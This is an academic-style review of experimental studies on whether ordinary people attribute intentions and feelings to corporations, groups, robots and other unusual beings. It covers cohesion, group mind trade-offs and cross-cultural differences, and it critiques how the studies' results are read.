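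Kurt Gray, Knobe and colleagues (2011) studied the effect of bodies more directly. They compared more and less revealing pictures of people, and in one experiment drew attention to a person's physical characteristics. Participants who focused on someone's body attributed less agency to that person but more experience, so they did not see the person as a mindless object. They also saw the person as less responsible for wrongdoing and more sensitive to harm. A company would then be an extreme case in the other direction, because it has no body and most people know it through its plans and announcements.

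However, everyone in those pictures had a body and could obviously feel. The experiments show that attention to a body changes how much feeling people notice in someone, but not that people require a body before attributing any feeling. The drop in agency also fits poorly with Knobe and Prinz's view that people judge thoughts without regard to the body.

### Missing behaviour

Sytsma and Machery think people may judge whether a company has feelings by looking for behaviour, such as the laughing and smiling they associate with joy, whatever they think about the company's makeup.

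Participants found it weird to say that Acme was eating a burrito or napping on a sofa, but natural to say that it was suing a rival or building a factory. The five things they rated that a company can do averaged between 6.2 and 6.7 for naturalness, about 4.9 points above the things that only an individual can do. The gap between non-phenomenal and phenomenal states in the list about Acme's mind was smaller, at about 3.6 points.

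Depression is an example of how such judgments might affect attributions of feelings. In their example of a company short of cash, Knobe and Prinz treat depression as an abstract pattern of causes and effects, but Sytsma and Machery suspect that people think of something more concrete. They searched the web for "recognizing depression", and the first site they found listed disturbed sleep, changes in appetite and weight, and persistent headaches. If people associate depression with sleeplessness, it isn't surprising that "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" sounded about as weird as "Acme Corporation has insomnia".

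This evidence doesn't show whether people deny feelings to companies because companies lack the right behaviour or because they lack a body, since a company would need a body to nap on a sofa, laugh or lose its appetite. Both explanations predict the same low ratings. Their predictions differ only for things that have either the behaviour or the body, but not both. If behaviour is what counts, people should attribute feelings to something made of the wrong material as long as they believe it acts like a person, and the enchanted chair fits this prediction well.

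In *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, Arico objects that a difference between companies and people can't explain a difference between two kinds of sentence about companies, such as those about intentions and those about pain, because a company is equally unlike a person in both cases.

Sytsma and Machery could reasonably reply that people will attribute a state to a company if it does the things that go with that state, even if it doesn't act like a person in general. A company can intend to release a product in January because releasing products is something companies do, but they do nothing that looks like wincing in pain. If this is right, people should find it easier to attribute emotions whose effects an institution can produce. Regret may be one of these, since a company can apologise, pay compensation and change its policy. That would help explain why "Acme Corp.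 regrets its recent decision" sounded so natural.

To show that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, Sytsma and Machery argue, researchers must establish both of the following:

- People ascribe phenomenal states to some agents and not to others.
- These judgments don't simply reflect differences in how the agents behave or function.

Sytsma and Machery don't deny that someone might have the concept and use laughter as a sign of it. They only think we can't tell from the ratings of companies whether people do, because companies behave so differently from people.

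They admit that comparing a robot with a human who does the same things only partly solves the problem, because a reader may still assume that the human can do many other things that the robot can't.

### Humans with computers for brains

Bryce Huebner's experiments come close to the kind of comparison Sytsma and Machery wanted. He described four beings: a human with an ordinary brain, a human with a computer processor instead of a brain, a robot with a human brain, and a robot with a processor. According to Knobe's article, the robot acted exactly like a human. Each participant read about one being and rated how far they agreed that it had a certain belief and a certain feeling. The feeling was pain in the first experiment (95 people) and happiness in the second (109 people).

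If people judge by behaviour alone, they should attribute beliefs and feelings equally to all four. If they also consider makeup when judging feelings, they should attribute the same beliefs to all four but fewer feelings to the three unusual beings.

Ratings of belief didn't differ significantly between the four beings in either experiment (p = 0.083 and p = 0.74). Ratings of feelings did. Here is how each unusual being compared with the ordinary human:

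| | Feels pain | Feels happy |
|---|---|---|
| Human body, processor | Lower (p = 0.014) | Lower (p = 0.041) |
| Robot body, human brain | Lower (p = 0.027) | No significant difference |
| Robot body, processor | Lower (p < 0.001) | Lower (p = 0.004) |

Replacing either the brain or the body lowered the ratings for pain, which supports an explanation based on physical makeup over one based on behaviour. But people were divided about the mixed cases. Of the 25 who read about the human with a processor, 11 agreed that he could feel pain, 8 disagreed and the rest were undecided. Of the 23 who read about the robot with a human brain, 9 agreed and 7 disagreed. Unusual materials seem to make people less sure whether something has feelings, whereas the average of 1.8 for Acme suggests that most people were quite sure in its case.

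The data also don't establish that a being's makeup matters more for feelings than for beliefs, because the drop from belief to feeling didn't differ significantly between beings in either experiment (p = 0.13 and p = 0.16). Only about 25 people read about each being, so Huebner could easily have missed a real difference.

In Scientific American, Knobe adds that people attributed more consciousness to a being with a human-looking body, even when the researchers took its brain or processor into account. Huebner's pairwise comparisons support this for pain, but only among beings with human brains. The human body made no significant difference to attributions of pain when both beings had processors, or to attributions of happiness whether they had brains or processors.

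Knobe and Prinz's rule against agents made of other agents doesn't explain how people judged Huebner's beings, because none of them consists of other agents. To explain both the company and the robots by physical makeup, Knobe and Prinz would have to add that people prefer to attribute feelings to things with flesh and brains. But the enchanted chair had neither, and people still thought it could be happy or sad. Sytsma and Machery can explain the chair and the company, but to explain the robots they have to suppose that readers doubted the story and imagined the robot behaving less like a human than described.

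When Sytsma asked participants to justify their view that a simple robot couldn't feel pain, they tended to mention that it was metal, mechanical or non-biological. People aren't always right about the reasons for their judgments, but this is fairly direct evidence that physical makeup matters, and it probably does count against robots. It is less clear that we need makeup to explain why people deny feelings to companies much more firmly, since companies also show none of the behaviour that usually suggests feelings.

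### Eyes, movement and interaction

People might begin to attribute feelings to something before they have reasoned about its body or its behaviour at all. Arico, Fiala and colleagues (2011), in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*, call their version of this idea the Agency Model. It describes a process with four steps:

1. A person encounters something with simple features such as eyes, distinctive motion or interactive behaviour.
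2. These features lead the person to classify the thing as an agent, automatically and without deliberation.
3. Having classified it as an agent, the person feels inclined to attribute conscious states to it, such as pain and happiness.
4. The person may then reflect and reject the inclination, for instance on remembering that a moving shape on a screen has no mind.

In this model, "agent" means only something that sets off this quick reaction, so a corporation can be a group agent without being an agent in this sense. The model builds on the psychologist Susan Johnson's hypothesis that cues like these lead infants to classify something as an agent, and then to follow its gaze, imitate it and attribute goals to it. Arico and his colleagues added the attribution of consciousness to these responses.

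Eyes, movement and interaction can prompt people to attribute feelings. A company has no eyes, nobody sees it move, and it usually interacts with people through employees, who have eyes of their own. A reader who sees the name "Acme Corporation" therefore encounters none of these cues and is not inclined to attribute joy or pain to the company.

If the model is right, even people who are sure that a thing feels nothing should take longer to answer "no" when the cues are present, because they must overcome an inclination to answer "yes". Neither of the other accounts gives a reason to expect this delay. Arico and colleagues therefore asked participants to decide as quickly as possible whether things such as insects, plants and vehicles could have various properties, including conscious states.

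Participants attributed conscious states to insects more often than to plants, vehicles or moving natural objects. They also took longer to deny conscious states to insects than to vehicles and moving natural objects, as the model predicts. But *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (Björnsson and Shepherd, 2020) reports that participants were slow to deny conscious states to plants as well. Plants have no eyes and hardly move, so something other than eyes or movement must have slowed those answers. People may hesitate over anything alive, which could also explain their slow answers about insects. Or they may have taken longer over insects because they were unsure whether an insect can feel pain.

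Even if the reaction times fully supported the model, it would not easily explain the asymmetry. Acme has no eyes and doesn't move, which should make people reluctant to attribute any mental state to it, yet they found it perfectly natural to say that Acme intends to release a new product. In *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, Arico mostly treats phenomenal and non-phenomenal states together because his participants did. But none of his sentences attributed beliefs or intentions, so his data can't justify treating Acme's plans the same way as its pain.

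Arico considers a modified account in which people have a separate category for group agents, with its own cues. These cues would lead people to attribute a narrower range of mental states and wouldn't prompt them to attribute feelings. He rejects this as an unnecessary complication, but a separate category would explain why people accept that companies have intentions, which the simple model does not.

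Defenders of the Agency Model could instead say that people know companies make plans, and so might conclude on reflection that a company has intentions, without feeling any quick inclination to think so. In *You, Robot* (2014), Fiala, Arico and Nichols argue that people judge robots by the same combination of fast and slow processes that they use for everything else. But if people can attribute intentions to a company by reflection, the model's defenders need to explain why people don't attribute feelings to it the same way. The most likely explanations are that people think a company lacks the right body or can't behave in the right way, so the Agency Model would have to include part of a rival model.

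### A machine that could have acted otherwise

Björnsson and Shepherd wondered whether perceived agency also affects people's considered judgments. They use "agency" mainly to mean the capacity for free and responsible action. They described a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human. In one version, its mechanisms are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. In the other, the same inputs can produce different behaviour.

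Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the machine probably had a conscious mental life, in which it consciously saw colours, had emotions and made decisions. The average was 2.54 for the deterministic machine and 4.17 for the other machine. Since the word "decisions" might have caused the difference, Björnsson and Shepherd removed it and ran the study again with 79 people, and the averages were 2.71 and 3.98.

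In a third study, participants also judged whether the machine had free will, made deliberate choices, knew right from wrong and was morally responsible. The deterministic story affected all these judgments. Björnsson and Shepherd's analysis suggests that the story made people less willing to attribute consciousness to the machine at least partly because it made the machine seem less like an agent.

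The machine had the same humanlike form and much the same outward behaviour in both stories, so people must respond to something besides materials and visible behaviour. They might be responding to agency or to the impression of a mechanism. Adleberg (2013), in *The Thought Experiments Are Rigged*, argues that understanding a system mechanistically inhibits people from seeing it as something with a mind. If so, the details Knobe and Prinz included to make the depression of a company short of cash plausible could have the opposite effect.

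Björnsson and Shepherd didn't ask about companies, and it is unclear how their result would apply to them. People readily say that companies decide things, and they blame boards for harm. If seeing something as a responsible agent encourages people to attribute consciousness to it, they should be more willing to attribute feelings to companies than they are. Perhaps people think that companies lack free will, or that a company's decisions follow mechanically from its policies. But a lack of agency is a strange explanation for why people deny feelings to companies, because they still grant companies the states that go with agency.

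### What people want to know

Knobe and Prinz also looked at why people care what goes on in other minds. When asked why somebody might want to know whether fish have memories, participants tended to mention predicting or controlling what fish do. When asked the same about feelings, they tended to mention how we ought to treat fish.

People may deny feelings to companies because of how they usually deal with them, rather than because of what companies are like. Investors, customers and competitors often try to predict what a company will do, and thinking about what it wants and believes helps them do this. They seldom have to decide whether to spare it pain. People may therefore be used to thinking about a company's plans but not about its feelings.

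Adam Waytz and Liane Young (2014) made a related proposal that people attend to something's capacity to think and plan when they want to understand and predict it, and to its capacity to feel when they want a social bond with it. Wanting a social bond is different from moral concern, since a person can care how fish are treated without wanting to bond with them. But on either view, people's purposes affect which mental states they attribute.

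In principle, this makes the explanation easy to separate from the others. Researchers could give everyone the same description of a company, ask half to predict its next move and half to judge whether a regulator had treated it fairly, and then ask everyone about its plans and its distress. If the fairness group attributed more distress to the company, only an account based on purposes would explain the difference, because the company's makeup, behaviour and surface features would be the same for both groups. The researchers would also have to check that the fairness question hadn't simply made people think of the employees.

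Having no reason to wonder whether a company has feelings doesn't explain why people say it has none. Someone who has never considered whether Acme can feel happy or sad might be expected to choose the middle of the scale, but Knobe and Prinz's participants averaged 1.8, well below it, when asked directly. Few people have anything to gain from denying feelings to an imaginary company, whereas someone might deny feelings to fish so they can keep eating them with a clear conscience.

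The link between feelings and moral concern may also be looser than the fish study suggests. Huebner and Prinz told 89 people about a scientist who switched off an android and erased its program without asking permission. The android looked and behaved like an ordinary human. In one version it could feel pain, and in the other it had hopes, fears and other emotions. On a scale from 1 (completely permissible) to 7 (morally forbidden), the act averaged 3.10 in the pain version and 3.21 in the emotion version. Both averages are on the permissible side of the midpoint, so people evidently don't think that a capacity for feeling is enough to forbid such treatment. But the study had no version in which the android lacked feelings, so we can't tell whether feelings made people any more protective of it.

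An account based on purposes works better as an addition to the other accounts than as a replacement for them. People may want to know whether something can feel because they want to treat it properly, and then look at its body or behaviour to find out.

### Where the predictions differ

The table lists how each account predicts people will answer when asked whether a thing has feelings. The accounts make nearly the same predictions about corporations. A tightly coordinated group, such as a rowing crew pulling in time, would be a better test because it consists of several agents but visibly moves as one. The experiments on chairs, robots and insects included no such group.

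| What matters to people | Corporation | Enchanted chair | Humanlike robot | Tightly coordinated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body like a human one | No | No | Less than a human, if they know it is a machine | No, though each member has such a body |
| Not consisting of other agents | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Behaviour that goes with the feeling | No, except perhaps for states such as regret | Yes, if they think it can act happy or sad | Yes, if they believe that it behaves like a human | Only feelings that the group can express together, such as joy at winning |
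| Eyes, motion and interaction | No | Yes, because it makes requests and complains | A strong inclination to say yes, which they may reject on reflection | Some inclination to say yes, if it seems to move as a single thing |
| The purpose of the person judging | Rarely, unless they are deciding how to treat it | More if its welfare is at issue | More if its welfare is at issue | More if its welfare is at issue |
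| **Result so far** | 1.8 out of 7 for happy or sad | 5.6 out of 7 for happy or sad | Less pain than an ordinary human; mixed results for happiness | None from these experiments |

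## When a group is seen as a single thing

Psychologists use the term entitativity for the degree to which people perceive a collection as a single thing. A rowing crew pulling in time, for example, looks more like one thing than eight people waiting for a bus. The idea comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who wrote in 1958. He thought that a group has high entitativity when its members are close together, resemble each other, or share a fate or a goal (Tanibe, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019, *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions*).

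People notice such features when they sort groups into kinds. In *What is a group?*, Ploetner and colleagues describe a study in which adults sorted 40 real-life groups and rated them on characteristics such as shared goals, similarity and interaction. The participants distinguished intimate groups such as families, task groups such as sports teams, social categories such as women, and loose associations such as people waiting in the same place.

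Entitativity is different from group agency. A crowd leaving a stadium in matching scarves can look like one thing without having any way to make decisions as a group. A board with directors on three continents can vote by email to close a factory, though it may never look like one thing. Malle thinks that procedures like voting make a group an agent. He imagines a dean who asks which job candidate a department prefers. If the head of department says that the faculty like one candidate better, the dean will ask whether they have voted, because a spread of individual preferences isn't a decision by the department. Malle also expects that ordinary people won't treat a group as an agent if it lacks such procedures.

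### How people describe and explain what groups do

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of simple geometric shapes. According to *When shapes are more than shapes*, people described the shapes as living beings and saw something like a fight when one triangle vibrated near another. In *The perceived intentionality of groups*, Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres (1999) extended the study by replacing single shapes with groups of shapes that moved together. When the movement was structured enough, people were as likely to attribute a purpose to a group as to a single shape.

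The shapes had no procedures for making decisions, so coordinated movement must have been enough to make people talk about a group's goals, whether or not they believed the shapes really had any.

O'Laughlin and Malle (2002) studied how people explain a group's actions. People usually explain an intentional act by giving the agent's reasons, the beliefs and desires that led to the decision. They can also mention background factors that gave rise to those reasons. For example, someone might say that a teenager used drugs because she wanted to fit in, which is a reason, or because she grew up in a rough area, which is background. If people think that groups act intentionally, they should often explain a group's acts by giving reasons.

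Participants wrote down how they would answer a friend who asked, for example, why Nina used drugs or why the high school seniors did. All the groups in the first experiment were aggregates, whose members do the same thing independently, as when many New Yorkers each decide to see an exhibition. The later experiments added jointly acting groups, whose members plan and act together, as when an art club visits the exhibition. The table shows the percentage of explanations that gave reasons:

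| | Individuals | Jointly acting groups | Aggregates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 71% | Not tested | 56% |
| Second experiment | 71% | 81% | 62% |
| Third experiment | 66% | 86% | 46% |

Malle explains the low figures for aggregates by pointing out that their members may all have different reasons, so mentioning a background they share is easier than listing every reason.

The high figures for jointly acting groups surprised the researchers. Malle suggests that people may see such a group as even more of an agent than a single person, which he calls the hyperagent hypothesis. People can easily imagine a group deliberating, and a joint intention may seem stronger because it has survived disagreement among the members. He thinks propagandists exploit this, and cites Hitler's reported 1939 claim that Poland had always secretly intended to harm Germany.

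A simpler explanation is that joint acts more often have reasons that somebody stated aloud, which may be why people give reasons for them more often. One person can go to an exhibition on impulse, but a club can hardly go unless somebody suggests it and says why. We also can't tell from the percentages whose reasons people had in mind. "They wanted to see the paintings" explains the art club's visit equally well whether "they" means the club or its members.

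### More mind for the group and less for its members

Waytz and Young (2012) asked about a group and its members separately. They predicted that the more mind people attribute to a group, the less they attribute to each of its members.

In the first experiment, 24 people rated 20 groups, including blondes, Facebook users, the New York Yankees, the U.S. Marine Corps and McDonald's. They used scales from 1 to 7 to rate how much each group has a mind of its own, how much its average member has one, and how cohesive the group is. Across the 20 groups, ratings of the group's mind correlated at 0.87 with cohesion and at −0.60 with ratings of the members' minds. A second experiment, with 18 people and 20 different groups, produced correlations of 0.91 and −0.71.

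Sacchi and colleagues (2009) found a similar link when people judged their own group. American and Italian citizens who saw their group as more of a unit also attributed more intentions to it and felt it gave them more security.

Correlations like these can't separate cohesion from organisation. The Marine Corps is more cohesive than blondes, but it also has commanders and a way of making decisions. Waytz and Young therefore ran a third experiment in which they kept the groups the same and changed the descriptions. Sixty-two people read descriptions of twelve student clubs. In one version, the drama club's members were all seniors from Ypsilanti, Michigan, who lived in the same house and had recently performed together. In another, the members came from around the world, lived all over the city and had acted in separate casts. Neither description mentioned how the club made decisions.

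In the last experiment, 25 people watched two 44-second animations of fish. In one, fish of the same size swam in coordination. In the other, fish of different sizes swam without coordination.

The table shows the average ratings out of 7, with effect sizes (*d*) calculated from the published *t* statistics:

| | Cohesive clubs | Loose clubs | *d* | Coordinated fish | Uncoordinated fish | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
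| The group's mind | 4.48 | 3.15 | 0.74 | 4.72 | 3.36 | 0.50 |
| The average member's mind | 5.43 | 6.05 | −0.45 | 2.52 | 5.16 | −1.18 |
| The group's responsibility for what it does | 5.16 | 3.89 | 0.87 | 5.28 | 3.36 | 0.81 |
| A member's responsibility for what the group does | 4.49 | 3.38 | 0.74 | 4.16 | 2.68 | 0.67 |
| A member's responsibility for his or her own acts | 5.87 | 6.04 | Not significant | 2.80 | 5.44 | −1.26 |

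Participants attributed more mind to the coordinated school than to the average fish in it, and they held the school fairly responsible for what it did. A school of fish has no decision procedures, such as voting, so Malle's expectation that people won't treat a group without them as an agent seems too strict. The experiment also comes close to testing a tightly coordinated group such as a rowing crew, but participants weren't asked whether the school could feel anything.

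The trade-off was much weaker for people than for fish. Members of a cohesive club lost only 0.62 points, and participants still attributed more mind to them than to the club. Even that small loss may not mean that participants saw the members as having less of a mind. The first experiment explained "mind" partly as the capacity to think for oneself, and a student who lives and performs with the same people all year may think for herself less often without having any less of a mind.

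In *Lost in the crowd*, Morewedge, Chandler and colleagues (2013) similarly point out that none of the Boston Red Sox has less mental capacity because they all want to crush the New York Yankees. They therefore asked more directly about one individual's mind, showing 157 commuters in Boston a picture of a sea creature with four others and asking about its beliefs, desires, consciousness and intelligence. On a scale from 0 to 4, the creature's ratings averaged 1.47 when the others belonged to its own species and 1.91 when they belonged to a different one.

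They also tested whether seeing the resemblance matters. Sixty-six students looked at a photograph of three university employees and rated how well traits such as "imaginative", "curious" and "jealous" described them. The ratings averaged 41 out of 100 when the employees wore identical uniforms, 48 when they wore their own clothes, and 47 when they wore their own clothes but the students read that they normally wore a uniform. Seeing that people look alike evidently affects the ratings more than knowing that they belong together.

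These results suggest that belonging to a cohesive group reduces more than how independent people seem, although the effects are small. However, Morewedge and colleagues didn't ask about the group's mind, so they tested only the members' side of the trade-off.

### Responsibility

Waytz and Young found that participants attributed less mind to members of cohesive clubs but held them more responsible for the club's actions. So people don't always hold others responsible in proportion to how much mind they attribute to them. Participants may have assumed that everybody in a close-knit club takes part in whatever it does, whereas members of a loose club often don't.

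In the second experiment, a group's responsibility for its collective actions correlated at 0.87 with ratings of its mind, but the groups rated included brunettes and car owners, who do almost nothing collectively. The experiment on student clubs is better evidence because every club can act collectively.

If the same holds for crimes, a prosecutor who persuades a jury that the defendants were a tightly coordinated group could increase the blame on both the group and each member. Malle notes that the Allied prosecutors at Nuremberg treated the 24 principal defendants as conspirators, in effect as one group acting jointly. But Waytz and Young's participants judged responsibility in general rather than for a particular offence, and jurors who hear evidence about each defendant may be less willing to judge them together.

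### Whether a cohesive group seems to feel more

Waytz and Young defined mind in terms of planning, intending and thinking, which belong to agency. Their experiments therefore can't show whether people also attribute more experience to cohesive groups.

Tanibe and colleagues measured agency and experience separately. They had 117 students in the Tokyo area each read about a university club and a food manufacturer. In the cohesive versions, club members advised each other and often met socially, and the company's departments worked together. In the loose versions, members and departments mostly worked on their own. The students rated the group, and then its members, on 22 mental capacities, from 1 ("disagree") to 5 ("agree"). The researchers left out capacities that would sound unnatural for a group, such as hunger.

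Ratings of the groups formed the familiar dimensions of agency and experience. Ratings of the members also produced a third dimension, "other-recognition", which covers capacities for dealing with others. The table shows how much cohesion changed each rating, in standard deviations calculated from the published test results:

| | The club | Its members | The company | Its members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
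| Agency | +2.0 | −0.9 | +1.9 | −0.3 (p = 0.068) |
| Other-recognition | +2.1 | +1.1 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| Experience | +0.9 | No significant change | +0.8 | No significant change |

The descriptions themselves probably caused some of these changes. The cohesive versions mentioned cooperation and frequent contact, which already imply that the group has goals and that its members communicate well. The rise in experience is harder to explain this way, because the descriptions didn't mention feelings. But the cohesive club also held more recreational events, so readers may have pictured its members having fun together.

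The results also bear on why the trade-off occurs. Waytz and Young suggested three possible explanations:

- Cohesion affects the two judgments separately, because a unified group seems single-minded and a varied one seems full of independent minds.
- People have only a limited amount of mind to attribute, so whatever they give the group they take from its members.
- Once people have found one mind that explains what happened, they have little motive to look for another.

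The idea that a group and its members share a fixed supply of mind doesn't fit the ratings of experience, because the groups gained experience and their members lost none. Tanibe and colleagues argue that the limit applies only to agency. One agent is enough to explain an action, but a recession can hurt a company and everyone who works there at the same time. The third explanation also fits, because people looking for the cause of an action have a reason to look for an agent but not for someone who feels.

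### "A group of people" and "people in a group"

The same company can seem to have more or less of a mind depending on how a sentence describes it. Cooley, Payne and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Paradox of Group Mind*. They first compared groups with individuals across 19 categories, including companies, nationalities and dogs, using ratings from 177 participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, groups scored about 10 points lower than individuals for agency and about 18 points lower for experience.

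In the next study, 249 people read about an individual accountant, "an accounting company comprised of 15 people", or "15 people who compose the accounting company". In a third study, 242 people read about a small company, 20 employees who compose one, or a man. In every version, hackers broke in and the victim went bankrupt. Participants then rated the victim's capacity for pain and suffering, its capacity for intentions and goals, and their own sympathy.

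| | The company | The people who compose it | An individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm: experience (−10 to 10) | 2.67 | 7.53 | 6.56 |
| Accounting firm: agency (−10 to 10) | 5.05 | 6.41 | 6.59 |
| Hacked firm: pain and suffering (0 to 100) | 75.75 | 89.37 | 91.45 |
| Hacked firm: intentions and goals (0 to 100) | 82.80 | 90.30 | 92.35 |
| Hacked firm: sympathy (0 to 100) | 72.44 | 85.11 | 87.68 |

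Putting the people first raised ratings of the accounting firm's experience by almost five points and of its agency by less than one and a half. The firm's ratings also no longer differed significantly from an individual's. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for how warm and competent participants thought the target was, so a stereotype of companies as cold probably doesn't explain it.

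"15 people who compose the accounting company" refers to fifteen people, while "an accounting company comprised of 15 people" refers to a company. Participants were therefore rating different things, although Cooley and colleagues say the two wordings differ only in emphasis and give the same information. Nobody doubts that accountants can feel hunger or fear, two of the states in the measure of experience.

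The versions of the hacking story also differed in their facts. Hackers broke into the company's private accounts in one version and into the accounts of the 20 employees in another. Losing one's own money is worse than seeing one's employer lose money, so participants had good reason to feel more sympathy for the employees, whatever they thought about the company's mind.

A statistical analysis was consistent with the wording affecting sympathy by changing how much mind participants attributed to the victims, more through experience than agency. But the researchers didn't vary perceived mind independently of the story, so sympathy might instead have led participants to rate the victims' capacity to suffer more highly.

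Cooley and colleagues also expect "refugees in a camp" to receive more charity than "a camp full of refugees". This is plausible, but they tested the change in wording only on companies. Both refugee phrases mention people, so the difference could well be smaller than the one between a company and its employees.

### Cohesion and the asymmetry

In the study by Tanibe and colleagues, cohesion raised ratings of agency more than twice as much as ratings of experience, at least when measured in standard deviations, so the higher ratings for experience don't seem to weaken the asymmetry between thoughts and feelings. Even the cohesive groups averaged only about 3 out of 5 for experience, the middle of the scale. Cohesion seems to make people less inclined to deny that a group feels, without making them willing to say that it does. The participants were also all students in Japan, and Kashima and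 colleagues (2005) suggest that people in East Asia may not give individuals the same priority over groups as North Americans do.

The increase could also come from a summative reading, on which a group feels something if its members do. But students can't have rated a club's capacity for joy just by thinking of its members' capacity for joy, because members scored higher than the group in every version and cohesion changed only the group's rating.

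A more careful version fits better, in which "the club is joyful" may require most members to be joyful at once. Anyone can feel joy, but people who share goals and spend their evenings together are more likely to feel it at the same time. Cohesion would then raise the group's rating without changing what people think each member can feel. Tanibe and colleagues similarly propose that people attribute a feeling to a group because they expect its members to react alike, but they also suppose that people then see the group itself as having the feeling.

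The accounting firm results are some evidence that people don't all read such descriptions summatively. If everyone had taken the company to mean its fifteen people, the two wordings should have received similar ratings. Answers about the company also varied much more than answers about the people who compose it (standard deviations of 5.57 and 3.11), as we would expect if some participants were thinking about the company itself and others about its staff. An average near the middle of the scale, like the one for cohesive groups in Tokyo, could result from the same kind of split.

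## Differences between cultures

The people who rated sentences about Acme Corporation were Americans, or at least were studying in America, and they answered in English. Their reluctance to say that a company feels joy could be a local habit and not a general fact about how people think of groups. Cultures might differ in any of these ways:

- People in some places may be readier to treat a group as an agent that makes plans and answers for what it does.
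- People in some places may be readier to say that a group has feelings.
- In some places the asymmetry may be missing, so that people accept a company's joy or pain as easily as its plans.

People in one culture could be quicker to treat groups as agents than people in another, but no more likely to attribute feelings to them. For example, someone can hold a bank responsible for a trader's losses and still find it absurd to say that the bank is sad about them.

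### Blaming the trader or the bank

Tanya Menon and colleagues (1999) compared newspaper articles about "rogue traders", employees whose unauthorised deals cost their firms large sums. According to *Culture, essentialism, and agency* (Kashima and colleagues, 2005), a Japanese newspaper mentioned the trader's organisation more often than the trader, and an American newspaper did the reverse. Menon's team also gave students in the United States and Hong Kong stories in which one member's behaviour had bad consequences for the group. The American students consistently blamed the individual more than the group, but in two of the experiments the Hong Kong students blamed both equally. In related experiments by Chiu and colleagues (2000), Hong Kong students blamed the group more than the individual.

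Menon and colleagues explained this by dispositions, the lasting traits that lead a person or group to behave in a certain way. They expected Americans to attribute events to a person's dispositions, and East Asians to attribute them more to a group's. In *Culturally Conferred Conceptions of Agency*, Morris, Menon and Ames developed this into a general theory that people learn what kinds of thing can act from their culture's texts and institutions. Americans mainly learn that individual persons act, while people in other cultures learn to put more weight on groups, or on deities and fate.

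A group can have dispositions without having a mind, however. If a bank supervises its traders badly, that is a lasting trait of the bank and a good reason to blame it, but it isn't a belief or a desire. *Distributing cognition* (Huebner, 2008) describes the newspaper study as an analysis of headlines that ascribed intentional states to groups and individuals. According to Kashima and colleagues, however, Menon's team only compared how often each newspaper referred to the organisation and to the trader. These counts are evidence about whom journalists consider important to a story, and because the study used one newspaper per country, they could partly reflect a house rule about naming employees.

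### Eight countries

Kashima and colleagues asked more directly about mental states. They surveyed 882 undergraduates in Japan, South Korea, Hong Kong, Australia, Britain, the United States, Belgium and Germany, with the questions translated into each sample's main language. Each student answered about an individual person, a family, a group of friends or a society. The researchers wanted to distinguish between regarding a group as real because it seems to have an essence (an underlying nature that is hard to change) and regarding it as real because it seems to be an agent.

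To measure essence, one study had students in eight countries rate, from 0 to 100, how likely someone who behaved warmly on one occasion was to do so on another. For groups, the students rated how likely a different member was to behave the same way. The average ratings were 60 for an individual, 50 for a family, 47 for friends and 44 for a society. Individuals scored highest in nearly every country, though the differences in Australia were not significant. The comparison is uneven, because a person is bound to resemble himself more than he resembles another member of his group. But students also judged individuals slightly harder to change than groups, and that difference didn't vary significantly between countries.

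For agency, students rated how normal it sounded to use verbs such as "planned", "wanted" and "decided" of each subject, from 1 ("somewhat odd") to 5 ("perfectly normal"). The last column is the difference between the ratings for an individual and for a society:

| | Individual | Family | Friends | Society | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| South Korea | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
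| Hong Kong | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Australia | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Britain | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| United States | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Belgium | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Germany | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The kind of subject made a significant difference in all five Western countries but in none of the three East Asian ones. These differences varied significantly between countries (p < 0.01), although the effect was small.

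In the table, East Asian students rated societies at 3.5 or 3.6, below the 3.8 in the English-speaking countries and above the figures for Belgium and Germany. They differed from English speakers mostly in rating individuals lower. These ratings don't support Huebner's conclusion from this study that people raised in East Asia are "far more willing" than Westerners to ascribe agency to groups. Kashima and colleagues warn that people in different countries may use a rating scale differently, and therefore rely on comparisons within each country. They suggest that East Asian "collectivism" may be a weaker form of individualism, in which people distinguish less sharply between a person and a group.

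Hong Kong fits even this description only loosely. Its difference of 0.4 is closer to Britain's than to Japan's, and the overall test for Hong Kong (F = 2.26, p ≈ 0.09) was fairly near significance with only about 26 students per subject. Ratings of the different verbs were also less consistent with one another there, with a reliability of 0.51 against 0.79 for the whole sample, so the ratings are noisier than elsewhere.

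None of the groups in the study was a company. Kashima and colleagues think East Asians may attribute more agency to companies and other working groups than to individuals, but they base this on earlier research about blame.

### The survey in Hong Kong

Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian (2010) studied cultural differences in whether people attribute feelings to groups. Their title, *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, alludes to a thought experiment in which the population of China imitates a brain. Critics of functionalism, the theory that mental states depend on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, find it obvious that such a system would feel nothing. Huebner and colleagues wanted to know whether people in other cultures share that intuition.

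Huebner says the survey was similar to Knobe and Prinz's and replicated their findings. Americans also found it more acceptable to ascribe mental states to individuals than to groups, but participants in Hong Kong showed no similar difference. Huebner suggests that people's willingness to attribute minds to groups is at least partly a product of culture. In the published paper, Huebner and colleagues apply this to consciousness and conclude that the intuition that there is nothing it is like to be a group is "to some extent, culturally specific".

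Huebner's summary gives no averages or sample sizes, and it covers mental states in general. A result of that kind is compatible with very different views about feelings. Suppose people rate one sentence about plans and one about feelings, for a company and for a person. In each row of this table the company averages 4 and so does the person:

| | Company plans | Company feels | Person plans | Person feels |
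|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk of feelings sounds odd about anyone | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Talk of feelings sounds as normal as talk of plans | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Talk of feelings sounds odd only about companies | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

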